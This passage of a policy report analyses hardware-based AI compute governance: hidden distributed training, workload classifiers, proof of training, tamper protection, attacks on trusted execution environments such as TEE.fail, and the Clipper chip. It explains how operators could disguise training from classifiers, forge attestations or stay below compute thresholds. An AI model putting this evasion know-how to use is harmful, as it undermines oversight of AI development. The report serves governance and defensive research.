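The last column matters most for judging the danger. The simulator first reduces the computation to allow for copies drifting apart and for losses from compression. It then reduces it again because each small site has too little memory for a large model, so the developer has to train a small one for much longer than is efficient. The $3.8 billion network uses about 75,000 H100s. Its model is about as good as one from an ordinary training run of 2.1 × 10^25 operations, which is Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023. Rahman's conclusion that hidden networks can produce models "as capable as current frontier models" is stronger than these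 figures support.

The results at the top of the range are also the least certain. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 operations. Rahman fitted the main efficiency estimates to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, then extrapolated them to as many as 250 times that number. The simulator also assumes that the developer has unlimited fresh data and can avoid detection for two years. But Covenant-72B did better in several respects than the simulator originally assumed.

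The 740 days come from a calculation of when a long run stops being worthwhile. If hardware, algorithms and budgets improve quickly, a developer who starts later can overtake one who started earlier. Rahman assumes a treaty has slowed all three. At present rates of improvement, the same formula gives about four and a half months, so a company evading only export controls would need several times as much hardware to reach the same total computation.

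Rahman writes that RAND's fixed set would directly block the communication DiLoCo needs. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's own simulations, in which reaching 10^25 operations costs $31 million at 100 megabits a second, one-eightieth of the 1 GB/s limit. The cost rises to $119 million at 30 megabits and $2.8 billion at 10, so a limit that seriously hindered this kind of training would have to be hundreds of times stricter than 1 GB/s. Larger pods would also make evasion easier than in Rahman's scenario, since they have more memory and a run would need fewer of them.

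Rahman rejects caps on internet speed and monitoring of internet traffic as countermeasures. Fast connections are common, and a developer can disguise the traffic. The paper recommends four other measures:

- **A chip registry with location checks**, which Rahman rates as highly effective against companies and moderately effective against states. Spreading out the hardware requires more chips in total, so more of them would have to go missing.
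- **Rewards for whistleblowers.** Hundreds of sites need many staff, any of whom could report the operation. Rahman expects this to work poorly against states.
- **A memory threshold.** Fifty older A100s have about the same speed as 16 H100s but three times the memory, which makes them attractive for hidden training. Registering every cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory would raise the cost of a 10^25 run by roughly half.
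- **Inspections at short notice**, preferably at several sites at once, because the newest methods can continue after losing some sites.

Location verification, another CNAS proposal, is the best of these for CNAS's purposes. O'Gara and colleagues likewise expect distributed training to affect location checks and licenses less than it affects limits on cluster size. The bandwidth limit might still delay a buyer who relies on standard software, but it is a poor basis for letting risky customers have powerful chips.

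### Inference and scientific computing

A bandwidth limit would have little effect on inference, the use of a finished model. A company can put a complete copy of a model in each pod and send different users' requests to different pods. The pods exchange little besides text, so a lawful business with 125 pods could serve 125 times as many users as one with a single pod.

Running a model within a pod works only if the pod has enough memory to hold it. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, while 256 have more than 20,000. A limit of eight chips would therefore interfere with lawful use of the largest models, but 256 chips would have ample memory for them. The limits would hinder some scientific simulations more than inference, because those simulations, like training, need fast links among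 thousands of chips.

The limit would also leave harmful inference unrestricted. Someone who had stolen a dangerous model could run as many copies as the chips allowed. The same loophole applies to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. Much of the work is generating attempts, which separate pods can do independently. Rahman therefore considers reinforcement learning easier to spread across sites than pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training.

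### Counting operations

Metering lets a chip's owner prove, or a regulator check, how much computation the chip has done, but it doesn't restrict anything by itself. Biden's reporting order is no longer in force, but other rules still depend on how much computation is used to train a model. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations.

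The H100 already has counters for operations, data transfers, instructions, memory use and power. According to CNAS, using them for governance should add no more overhead than customers already tolerate. Making the readings trustworthy is harder. During a run, a protected counter would add up the operations, and the chip's trusted execution environment (TEE) would read it through a connection that the owner cannot alter. As in remote attestation, the TEE would then sign a statement, which would give the total and the start and end times. The regulator would add up the totals from all the chips.

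The statement contains no code, training data or model parameters. Engineers have to protect the counter, its connection to the TEE, and the private key, since an owner who controls any of them can report a false total.

Signed statements also can't show whether the owner has left out some chips. If 33,000 chips each perform 3.1 × 10^21 operations, the total is just over 10^26. An owner who reports only 31,000 of them can present genuine signatures for 9.6 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. The regulator therefore needs a record of which chips took part, and the encrypted links proposed for bandwidth limits could supply one. Ansari adds that TEEs on GPUs do not yet support jobs that run on several GPUs, so they can't be used to verify a whole training run.

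The rule must also define what counts as an operation. An H100 does about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and work repeated after a crash uses operations without improving the model. A regulator could compare the counters with the standard estimate for training, which is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens should take about 6 × 10^24 operations. If the counters show five times that, the company would need to explain the difference.

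Ansari puts trustworthy metering in the "requires R&D" category and cites an estimate by Aarne, Fist and Withers that wide deployment would take another four years after the development work.

### Recognizing a training run

A total of the chips' computation includes other work as well as training. To identify the training, a regulator could use workload classification, which infers the type of work from measurements such as power draw. Ansari cites earlier classifiers that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but wrote in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested them against attempts to disguise workloads.

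Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran that test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They recorded nine standard Nvidia readings, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. Training is hard to hide partly because it includes a backward pass, which calculates the corrections to the model and takes about twice as many operations as producing an answer.

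The researchers then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to detect them. For each of 20 types of disguise, they tested a classifier trained only on the other types. It averaged 92 percent, but fell below 90 percent on five types and to 43 percent on the hardest. That disguise mixes genuine inference with small amounts of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute kind of training that adjusts a small add-on to the model and leaves the rest unchanged.

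A cloud company can use these results directly to check its customers, because it reads the counters itself. When the suspect owns the chips, the results hold only if hardware prevents the owner from disabling or falsifying the readings, a protection CNAS wants chipmakers to develop.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used measurements that the hardware's owner does not control. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of an H200 and sampled it ten million times a second. Five seconds of data let them separate training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. Their classifier initially caught diluted LoRA 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. After they added a rule that looks for a brief dip in power when the model updates, it caught at least 98 percent. The four disguises they tried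 also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

They tested only one GPU, and an inspector would need access to the building to install the probes and keep anyone from interfering with them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) considers measuring the whole building instead. In its simulations, training produces a regular rhythm in the power supply that inference does not, but noise from inference makes the rhythm harder to find.

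Even a good classifier would raise many false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier misclassified other work as training about 3 percent of the time. In a data center where 100,000 chips were doing only inference, that rate would produce about 3,000 false alarms in each round of readings. Large training runs keep thousands of chips busy for weeks, so a regulator could ignore brief or scattered alarms and investigate large groups of chips that repeatedly look like training.

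### Proving how a model was trained

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check that a company trained the model it says it trained, which neither a computation total nor a label can prove. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model's parameters during training, and the developer would keep the full snapshots and a record of the data. An inspector could later take one snapshot, repeat the next stretch of training with the declared data, and see whether the result matches the following snapshot. According to Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI*, the method is appealing because it avoids giving the regulator full access to the contents of a training run, which are a company's most sensitive intellectual property.

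The inspector can repeat a random sample of the run instead of all of it. If the run has 1,000 stretches and the company has lied about 50 of them, an inspector who repeats 60 has about a 5 percent chance (0.95^60) of missing all 50. But for a run of 10^26 operations, repeating those 60 stretches would still take around 1,900 chips for 90 days. Both sides would also have to trust the computers that did the checking. Shavit suggested a neutral cluster, because purely cryptographic proofs would take far too much computation.

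Later in 2023, Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud developed methods for proving which data a developer had used to train a model. One check relies on the fact that models tend to do unusually well on examples they have just seen. If a snapshot shows no such effect for the data the developer claims to have used, the record is probably false.

Newer work has done more to improve the evidence available to inspectors than to complete a method for proving what was trained. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all the data that passes through a cluster's connections. The developer could not easily change its account later, and the two sides would not need to trust the same chips. Inspectors would still have to check the developer's claims against the record. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from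 the University of Oxford, revives the neutral cluster as a data center that rival countries have verified together. It describes such a system as possible within a few years, given serious effort. Ansari classes proof of training as plausible but without a working prototype.

### What a total leaves out

Counters measure how much computation happened, and classifiers give a good idea of its type, but neither reveals its purpose. A run on protein sequences for a vaccine could produce the same readings as one for a weapon. A regulator needs evidence about the data as well as the total computation even to apply a separate threshold for biological models, such as the 10^23 operations in Biden's order.

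The amount of computation is also an uncertain indicator of how dangerous a model is. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or for verifying them. Only four give numbers, and their absolute limits on a training run range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Ansari describes how a company could get around any such limit on released models by training a large model, never releasing it, and using its answers to train a smaller one that falls below the threshold. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model, typically takes less than 1 percent of the original computation.

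Reinforcement learning makes the totals harder to interpret. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes six. If a developer learns once from every token the model generates, a quarter of the operations go into generation. If the developer discards nine attempts out of ten, the share rises to 77 percent. A classifier might label all of the generation as inference, so a rule that counted only "training" would miss most of the operations in the second case.

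A regulator could count generation toward the threshold whenever the results are used to train the model further, but it couldn't tell from the counters where the results go. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft treaty behind Rahman's scenario, instead sets a separate, lower limit for training after the first stage. The lower limit reflects how much a small amount of later training can achieve, but someone must still define what counts toward it.

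A model can often give a better answer by working on a question for longer, so its abilities can grow after training has ended and its training computation has been counted. Adding the computation used to answer users would not solve this problem, because a popular but harmless chatbot could use more than a dangerous model working for one customer. Thresholds are still useful for deciding which developers to examine first, but a regulator has to test a model to find out what it can do.

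### Keeping gaming chips separate

CNAS also wants a firmer division between gaming and data-center chips, which it calls "robust product differentiation". If gaming cards had a tamper-resistant bandwidth limit, the government could let companies export them freely while still controlling chips for large training runs. O'Gara and colleagues report that some customers have connected large numbers of gaming GPUs to train AI models, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service. Nvidia has a commercial reason to want the division too, since data-center chips cost much more.

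A limit on gaming cards would be awkward to engineer because Nvidia's recent models have no NVLink. They exchange data through PCIe, which games also use, so the limit would have to distinguish traffic between cards from ordinary gaming traffic. Like the limit on data-center chips, it would also be weak against training methods that need little communication. Rahman's memory threshold would not cover gaming cards, because it counts only high-bandwidth memory and they use a different type. The owner of a large collection of gaming cards would have to register it only if it exceeded the threshold for computing speed.

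The links between cards may not matter to a buyer who only wants to run models. A single Nvidia RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, enough for a compressed model with tens of billions of parameters. A bandwidth limit could make gaming cards less suitable for training large models, but each card would still run small ones well.

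## Protection against tampering

Operating licenses, location checks and trustworthy counters depend on parts of the chip that its owner must not be able to read or change. CNAS conceded in January 2024 that chipmakers do not usually design commercial security features to "defend against a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware". Chipmakers would have to harden these features before a government could rely on them for export enforcement. CNAS repeated the warning in its December 2024 paper.

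The weakness reflects what customers have wanted. According to RAND's 2024 paper, which Ansari quotes, Nvidia designed the H100's protections for cloud computing, where several customers share a machine, and they do not protect the GPU itself from physical attack. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of Nvidia's confidential computing, gives examples of attacks the company excludes, such as opening the chip's package to probe its memory or internal connections. Cloud customers can usually trust the data center's owner, but under an export rule the owner may be the one suspected of breaking the rule.

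Tamper-evident hardware shows lasting traces of interference, tamper-resistant hardware makes interference difficult, and tamper-proof hardware prevents it. Probably no chip is tamper-proof against every attacker, so the practical questions are how difficult an attack is and whether anyone would notice it.

### Minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings

CNAS's January report considers three settings, because the defenses a chip needs depend on where it is and who has it. The settings differ mainly in how much the owner wants to cheat and how much they would lose if caught.

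| Setting | Example | The owner's position | Suitable defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | An American cloud company reports its training runs to its own government | Has little to gain from cheating and a large business to lose | Signed firmware, protected keys and prompt updates |
| Covertly adversarial | A foreign data center wants to break its export terms but keep buying American chips | Will cheat only if nobody is likely to find out | Tamper-evident hardware and inspections |
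| Openly adversarial | A laboratory in China has a warehouse of smuggled H100s | Does not care who finds out | Hardware that withstands attack or disables itself |

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also distinguishes covert from overt adversaries and connects the distinction to the mechanism's purpose. If a chip only has to prove how its owner used it in the past, tamper evidence is enough, because nobody would accept a report from a chip with a broken seal. If the chip has to enforce a limit in the future, it must also stop working when someone attacks it, because otherwise the owner could accept the limit and later remove it.

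Ansari sorts attackers by capability instead. Commercial firms would mostly look for flaws in firmware or license checks. Well-funded private groups could add selective physical attacks using equipment that anyone can buy, and states with specialized laboratories could edit a chip's circuits. This scale does not always match CNAS's. For example, a smuggling ring may cheat openly but have no laboratory, and a government that has signed a treaty may have excellent laboratories but a strong reason to avoid leaving evidence.

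The setting can also change during a chip's life. In the Malaysian smuggling case, the chips were in a covertly adversarial setting while the smugglers expected an inspection, and in an openly adversarial one after they reached China. A location check is still useful after such a move because the chip stops responding. An operating license is harder to protect because it must resist attack for the chip's useful life. CNAS puts export enforcement ahead of international agreements, but a license on a smuggled chip needs stronger physical protection than one on a chip covered by a treaty that allows inspections.

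### Protecting keys and preventing leaks

The chip's private key needs the most protection. A key stored in fuses is a permanent physical pattern that a good laboratory might be able to read even with the power off. A physically unclonable function (PUF) avoids permanent storage. Each time the chip needs the key, it measures tiny manufacturing differences in its own circuits and calculates the key from them. Petrie and Aarne warn that the key still has to pass through the chip's circuits during use, where an attacker may be able to read it.

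A chip can also leak its key without anyone opening it. The time and power it needs to sign a message can vary slightly with the key, so someone who measures many signatures may be able to work the key out. Designers can make the calculation take the same time for every key. They can also use masking, which mixes random numbers into the intermediate steps so that power readings reveal less. Current TEEs are not secure against physical attack. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) lists PUFs and masking among possible ways to protect them.

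A brief disturbance in a chip's power supply can also cause a fault that makes the chip accept a signature it should reject, which could defeat both firmware verification and a license check. To prevent this, designers can add sensors that detect the disturbance, or have the chip repeat each important check and compare the results.

These precautions take up space on the chip. Judging from the published costs of protecting smartcards and payment terminals, Ansari doubts that they would fit in Petrie's small embedded security blocks. The objection is fair, but designing and testing the extra protection could be a bigger obstacle than space. Even if each block were three times as large, 10,000 of them would use only 1.5 percent of an H100's transistors.

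### Seals and inspections

CNAS calls tamper evidence a "promising and relatively feasible next step" after early firmware licenses. Petrie and Aarne suggest borrowing from nuclear monitoring, which uses seals and round-the-clock cameras. Most data centers already have such cameras. Some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but an owner would struggle to defeat the seals on a large share of a data center's chips unnoticed.

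Tamper-evident seals are useful only if someone inspects them. The United States could require inspections as a condition of selling chips to a data center in Malaysia, and a treaty could give inspectors access to declared sites in China. Inspectors cannot check smuggled chips whose location is unknown, so tamper evidence works only for chips whose buyers stay within the inspection system.

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips for tampering. If a data center has 10,000 chips and its owner has tampered with 100 of them, inspectors who examine 300 have about a 5 percent chance (0.99^300) of missing all the altered chips. If the owner has tampered with only one, the inspectors have a 97 percent chance of missing it.

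Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that secretly training a large model would require many compromised chips, but copying a powerful model out of a protected system might require only one. Inspecting a sample of chips therefore works well against secret training but poorly against theft.

Inspections also require a chip registry, as location checks do. Without one, an owner could put the altered chips in another building and show inspectors only the intact ones.

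Ansari argues that governance hardware should meet the standard used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which looks for evidence of cheating and does not need equipment that no state could break. This makes sense for a treaty, where a broken seal can lead to a diplomatic response. It also suits ordinary export customers, who want to keep buying chips and could be refused them if caught tampering. The standard is too weak for smugglers who have already vanished, because they face neither consequence.

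### Enclosures that react to intrusion

The hardware has to respond to tampering by itself where inspectors cannot go. A tamper-responsive enclosure surrounds the chip with a fine conductive mesh. Sensors continuously measure the mesh's electrical properties, which change if someone cuts or drills through it. Other sensors can detect radiation, lasers, or unusual voltages and temperatures. A battery keeps the sensors working when the machine is unplugged.

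What the enclosure should do next depends on what it is protecting. To prevent someone from stealing data or forging reports, it can erase the chip's keys. This is not enough to enforce a limit on use, because the processor might still run without them. For that purpose, Petrie and Aarne discuss ways to destroy the chip:

- A capacitor could send a damaging voltage through the chip's critical parts. This could be a retrofit, since it does not require a new processor.
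- Thousands or millions of antifuses, which form permanent connections when they receive a high voltage, could change the circuit so that it never works again. The designer would have to build them into the chip.
- A thin layer of reactive material could burn out essential components. This is the most experimental option.

An alternative that needs no battery is to use the enclosure as a physical unclonable function (PUF). The chip calculates its key from the electrical properties of the wall around it, so opening the wall changes the key. However, the measurement may take seconds, and some attacks require a response within milliseconds.

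Enclosures of this kind already protect specialized processors that store keys and encrypt data. The US government's FIPS 140 standard rates their security, and in April 2025 four devices sold by IBM and Private Machines had the highest rating. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available, and they could not estimate what doing so would cost per device.

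Cooling makes an AI accelerator harder to enclose. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and all that heat has to pass through the protective barrier. A barrier between the chip and its cooler would have to be very thin and conduct heat very well. A larger enclosure could contain the cooler too, but it would need openings for air or pipes for liquid. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal foam, which would leave no straight path for a tool, or moving the heat between two separate liquid loops.

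Larger enclosures are quicker to design, and one could hold a whole rack. But anyone who opened it, whether an attacker or a technician replacing a broken chip, would have access to every chip inside. The operator could avoid opening it for repairs by including spare chips. This would be easier in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks than in Google's grid of chips, where one failed chip can disrupt the routes between the others.

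False alarms would be expensive if the response to tampering were permanent. If one enclosure in 10,000 destroyed its chip by mistake each year, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose ten a year, which an operator could probably accept. The greater danger is a single event that affects many sensors. A cooling failure could heat thousands of chips at once, and the heat might trigger badly designed enclosures to destroy them all.

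### Attacks on commercial trusted execution environments

Academic researchers have recently shown that commercial TEEs resist someone with physical access poorly. They have mainly attacked technologies in server processors, including Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. TDX and SEV-SNP each protect a virtual machine, a software-based computer that shares a physical server with others. These technologies matter for AI chips because Nvidia's confidential computing depends on a protected virtual machine on the server's main processor.

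Two attacks made public in 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, broke SGX on servers with an older type of memory. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company disclosed TEE.fail, which works on the newer DDR5 memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that their equipment cost less than $1,000, mostly because they used secondhand parts. An earlier attack of this kind had cost about $170,000.

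The team extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel server, which let them sign false reports about what such a machine was running. They also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on one of AMD's latest server processors. They passed Nvidia's attestation check while running GPU workloads without any TEE protection, and presented an attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own.

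SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains that breaking the main processor's protection also breaks Nvidia's GPU attestation, because Nvidia uses the protected virtual machine as the trust anchor. The attack did not extract Nvidia's key from the GPU, so a location check that relies only on the GPU's own key should still work. A report of how much training a server has done could no longer be trusted if it relied on the main processor. Governance functions are therefore safer in a security module on the accelerator, as CNAS proposed, than in software on the server.

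This dependence continues in Nvidia's newer products. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes confidential computing across several GPUs in one system, with encrypted NVLink connections between them. Ansari's statement that TEEs cannot cover jobs on several GPUs is therefore out of date for a single Blackwell system. But a remote party needs an Intel TDX report as well as Nvidia's own to verify the system, and TEE.fail can forge the TDX report.

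In its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirms that its products are still not meant to withstand physical attacks like TEE.fail. AMD took the same position, and SC Media reported that neither company intended to issue mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the memory encryption in existing processors through an update, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) agrees that a fix requires hardware changes. The compulsory updates in CNAS's proposals therefore could not repair this flaw.

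The weakness came from a commercial compromise. Intel's older SGX processors for personal computers had stronger memory protection, but it could cover only 512 megabytes. For customers who needed more, Intel weakened the protection on its server processors so that it could cover up to a terabyte. This left those customers less secure against an attack that few of them expected.

In September 2026, another team disclosed the DDRop attack in coordination with Intel and AMD. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a small, low-cost device that interferes with protected virtual machines on both companies' processors and can forge Intel TDX attestations. The attacker also needs control of the server, which the owner of a data center already has (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026). The device runs at the memory's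 full speed and takes only minutes to install. Someone who could remove it as quickly might do so before an inspection, so an inspector would need a seal or a camera recording to know it had been there.

After TEE.fail, some services that rely on TEEs began checking whether their hardware was in a secure cloud data center. *TEE Anchor* similarly says that a tightly guarded building gives more protection against physical attacks. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* separates proof of what software a machine is running from proof of who controls the hardware and whether it is protected from tampering. A cloud customer can get the second kind of proof from the data center's operator, but a regulator enforcing an export rule can't rely on the operator's proof because the operator may be the one tampering.

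The accelerator itself may be harder to attack this way because its high-bandwidth memory is inside the chip's package, so an attacker cannot simply fit a device between the memory and its slot. This probably makes an attack more expensive, but a laboratory willing to open the package might still succeed.

### What one stolen key is worth

Each chip has its own key, so a thief who extracts one can impersonate only that chip. But separate keys help only if the verifier checks which chip is responding. The TEE.fail researchers needed one Intel key to deceive services that would accept any genuine Intel machine. A regulator with a chip registry would be harder to fool because it would expect a different key from each chip on its list.

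The protection also depends on each extraction requiring substantial resources. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors that extracts the secret from which each chip derives its attestation keys. Once such an attack works on one chip, an owner can run the same software on thousands of others of the same type, with little effort beyond the time it takes to run, even though every chip holds a different secret.

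Physical attacks usually cost more to repeat, and Ansari argues that even a state would find it economically implausible to edit or probe thousands of chips individually. This is convincing for work that requires a skilled technician and a specialized microscope, but less so for attacks that engineers can make routine. Suppose a laboratory spends $20 million developing an attack and $2,000 using it on each chip. The average cost is $202,000 per chip for 100 chips but only $2,200 per chip for 100,000. A government with a large stock of smuggled accelerators could afford to develop the attack and to destroy some chips in the process.

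The price of equipment for attacking server memory has fallen from $170,000 to less than $1,000, so attacks that are expensive today may not stay expensive. A chip may remain useful for five years or more, and an attack discovered in the fourth year would work on every copy already sold.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple designed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) to combine physical protection with rules that governments could change later. The design adds a guarantee processor, a small computer that monitors the accelerator and checks whether its work follows the rules. A secure enclosure surrounds both the accelerator and the guarantee processor.

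In the version that gives the guarantee processor most control, all data going in or out of the accelerator passes through it. It can then do three jobs:

1. Record and check the data and instructions that the accelerator receives.
2. Encrypt outgoing data so that only approved chips can read it, which could also limit the size of a cluster.
3. Sign a statement that the work followed a rule, such as a cap on total operations, without revealing the model or the exact total.

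Petrie and Aarne call this arrangement an interlock. Its main advantage is that the guarantee processor does not have to rely on the accelerator's own counters or firmware. Its designers could therefore publish and audit the small processor without asking Nvidia to reveal how its GPUs work. The disadvantage is that the processor has to keep up with the data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take computation equal to about 3 percent of the chip's capacity. Encrypting all traffic to its high-bandwidth memory would take about 11 percent, so it makes more sense to put the memory inside the enclosure.

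The enclosure erases the secrets on both processors if someone tries to open it. It can also be set to destroy the accelerator by blowing microscopic fuses. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) separates this response from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. The guarantee processor could still enforce an operating license, so the separation doesn't protect owners from a refusal to renew that license.

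Chipmakers could build the guarantee processor into a new accelerator, which would give the best security. To save time, another company could add it to existing servers, for example by replacing the network card that connects each server to the rest of the cluster. An attacker could disconnect an add-on more easily, so this version relies more on the enclosure.

Inspections would begin at the factory, because a state could also try to compromise chips before they were sealed. Aarne and Petrie propose testing one in every 1,000 finished devices, chosen at random. The tests would include triggering the self-disabling mechanism and imaging the chip. If someone had put 1,000 compromised devices into production, this would have about a 63 percent chance of catching at least one. They would also distribute devices to customers at random, to prevent an attacker from buying the compromised batch.

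Aarne and Petrie expect the enclosure to be harder for rival countries to trust than the software. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that code follows its specification, but they have no equally good method for checking a physical barrier. Existing commercial enclosures may also be too weak for a treaty, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that countries design a new one together.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) commissioned the three-part FlexHEG study. A prototype built by April 2025 took detailed measurements of power use, which could help identify what an accelerator was doing, but it did not test the most difficult part of the proposal, a secure enclosure around a working accelerator. A year later, Ansari still classed FlexHEG's verification system as "requires R&D". According to the original proposal, early versions "may need to compromise on security".

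### The estimate of 18 months to four years

CNAS estimates that adequate hardware security would take 18 months to four years, assuming that companies such as Nvidia commit their own engineers and build on their chips' existing security features. The estimate covers both tamper evidence and tamper-proofing, which are very different tasks. Eighteen months is plausible for seals, firmware or an external enclosure, but seems too short for a major change to the processor. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that such changes take Nvidia about three years from design to release.

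The estimate, made almost three years ago, counts time from when the firms begin serious work. There is little public evidence that they have begun on data-center accelerators. Nvidia has improved confidential computing and released software that can locate chips, but neither provides the physical protection CNAS proposed.

AMD has started selling such protection in a different market. On November 12, 2026, it announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips, according to a press release on TechPowerUp (*AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*). AMD designed them to protect sensitive information from sophisticated physical attacks. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) describes the protection as part of the silicon on the back of the chip.

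The announcement shows that a leading chipmaker can bring this kind of protection to market. But the Versal AI Edge series is for smaller embedded systems, and AMD has not shown that the same approach would work on a data-center accelerator. Accelerators usually lose most of their heat through the back of the chip, so any protective layer there would have to let heat through.

Other estimates are less optimistic or cover more of the process:

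- **Petrie and Aarne** allow one to four years to add new hardware to all the leading accelerator designs. Using Epoch AI's data, they add 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace older ones in frontier AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years.
- **Ansari** cites CNAS's range, and its allowance of another four years for wide deployment, without making a separate estimate.
- **Barnett and colleagues**, whom Ansari cites, rate on-chip mechanisms at "low technological readiness" because there are no working prototypes.
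- **O’Gara and colleagues** give no timetable and treat protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge.

Petrie and Aarne's figures are also not fully independent, because Aarne co-wrote the CNAS report. The more independent assessments give reasons for doubt but no alternative estimate in years. CNAS's range is therefore an informed guess that nobody has tested by trying to build the hardware.

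If leading firms began in December 2026, the first adequately protected chips would arrive between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, based on CNAS's range. Deployment would take four more years, ending between 2032 and 2034. FlexHEG's designers had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, before companies finished the biggest data centers now under construction. Building the features into new chips could not have met that date even if work had started in April 2025, when Petrie and Aarne published their estimate, because their fastest case would have ended around the end of 2028.

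Weaker protection could be ready sooner, and CNAS recommends introducing protection in stages. The government would first allow exports of chips with modest security features to lower-risk destinations, and require stronger features for more dangerous ones. CNAS also wants the Department of Homeland Security to run red-teaming programs, in which experts attack the hardware to find its flaws, and suggests beginning with a public prize for breaking the security of today's AI chips. The prize would be a cheap way to improve the 18-month estimate. If outside teams could extract a key from an H100 within a few months, 18 months would look far too short for export enforcement against a state.

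## Privacy, back doors and the trust of buyers

Tamper protection stops a chip's owner from changing the parts that enforce a rule, but also makes it harder for an honest owner to find out what those parts do. Buyers may worry that the chip will reveal what they are computing, that hackers or spies will use the enforcement mechanism to break in, or that whoever controls the mechanism will use it to pressure them.

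These dangers can arise separately. An operating license gives the issuer power over the data center without necessarily revealing anything about a customer's model. A protected meter may show when a company is training something large, but it can't stop a chip. People often use "back door" for all of these problems, although the term properly means a hidden way into a system.

### The Clipper chip

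Both sides of the debate cite the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government announced in April 1993. Blaze, who was a young cryptography researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time, tells the story in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011). In 1992, AT&T had announced a device that encrypted telephone calls. The government worried that criminals would use it to avoid wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed a system that investigators could decrypt. AT&T switched to the new chip, and the government agreed to buy many of the devices.

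The system relied on "key escrow", which means that the government kept a copy of every chip's secret key. An encrypted call worked roughly like this:

1. The two devices agreed on a session key, a temporary secret for that call.
2. Each chip encrypted the session key with its own permanent key. It combined the result (80 bits) with its serial number (32 bits) and a checksum (16 bits), encrypted the whole package and sent it to the other chip.
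3. The receiving chip tested the checksum. If the test failed, the chip refused to decrypt the call.
4. Investigators who had tapped the line could read the serial number and take it to two escrow agencies, each of which held one share of the chip's permanent key. With both shares, they could recover the session key and listen to the call.

The receiving chip did not have the sender's permanent key, so it could test the package only by its checksum. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values. Blaze showed that a user could try packages until the chip accepted one, after about that many attempts. The accepted package would be useless to investigators, so the user would get strong encryption without the wiretap access. The NSA had supplied the test device, a card containing a related chip, and had agreed to let Blaze publish the results.

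CNAS and Nvidia both cite Clipper's security flaws as a warning about back doors. The flaw Blaze found let users escape the government's control, but it did not let outsiders listen to calls. He found it through the chip's normal interface, without defeating its tamper-resistant hardware. The flaw is therefore a better warning about enforcement than about privacy. Current licensing designs use signatures far too long to guess, but an equally small mistake elsewhere could let owners avoid the license.

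The privacy objection would have applied even to a flawless Clipper chip. The escrow agencies held a copy of every user's key, so anyone who stole their database, or had enough authority over them, could have decrypted calls. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997), which Blaze co-wrote, examined the risks and costs of government access to encryption keys in general.

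Clipper also failed commercially. AT&T was the only company to make a full product with it, priced at more than $1,000 each, and Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip* describes the chip as defunct by 1996. Criminals had no reason to choose encryption that the government had announced it could break, and honest customers could increasingly use software instead. In a June 1994 floor statement archived by the digital rights group EFF, Congressman Jack Brooks argued that the government's encryption policy endangered American competitiveness.

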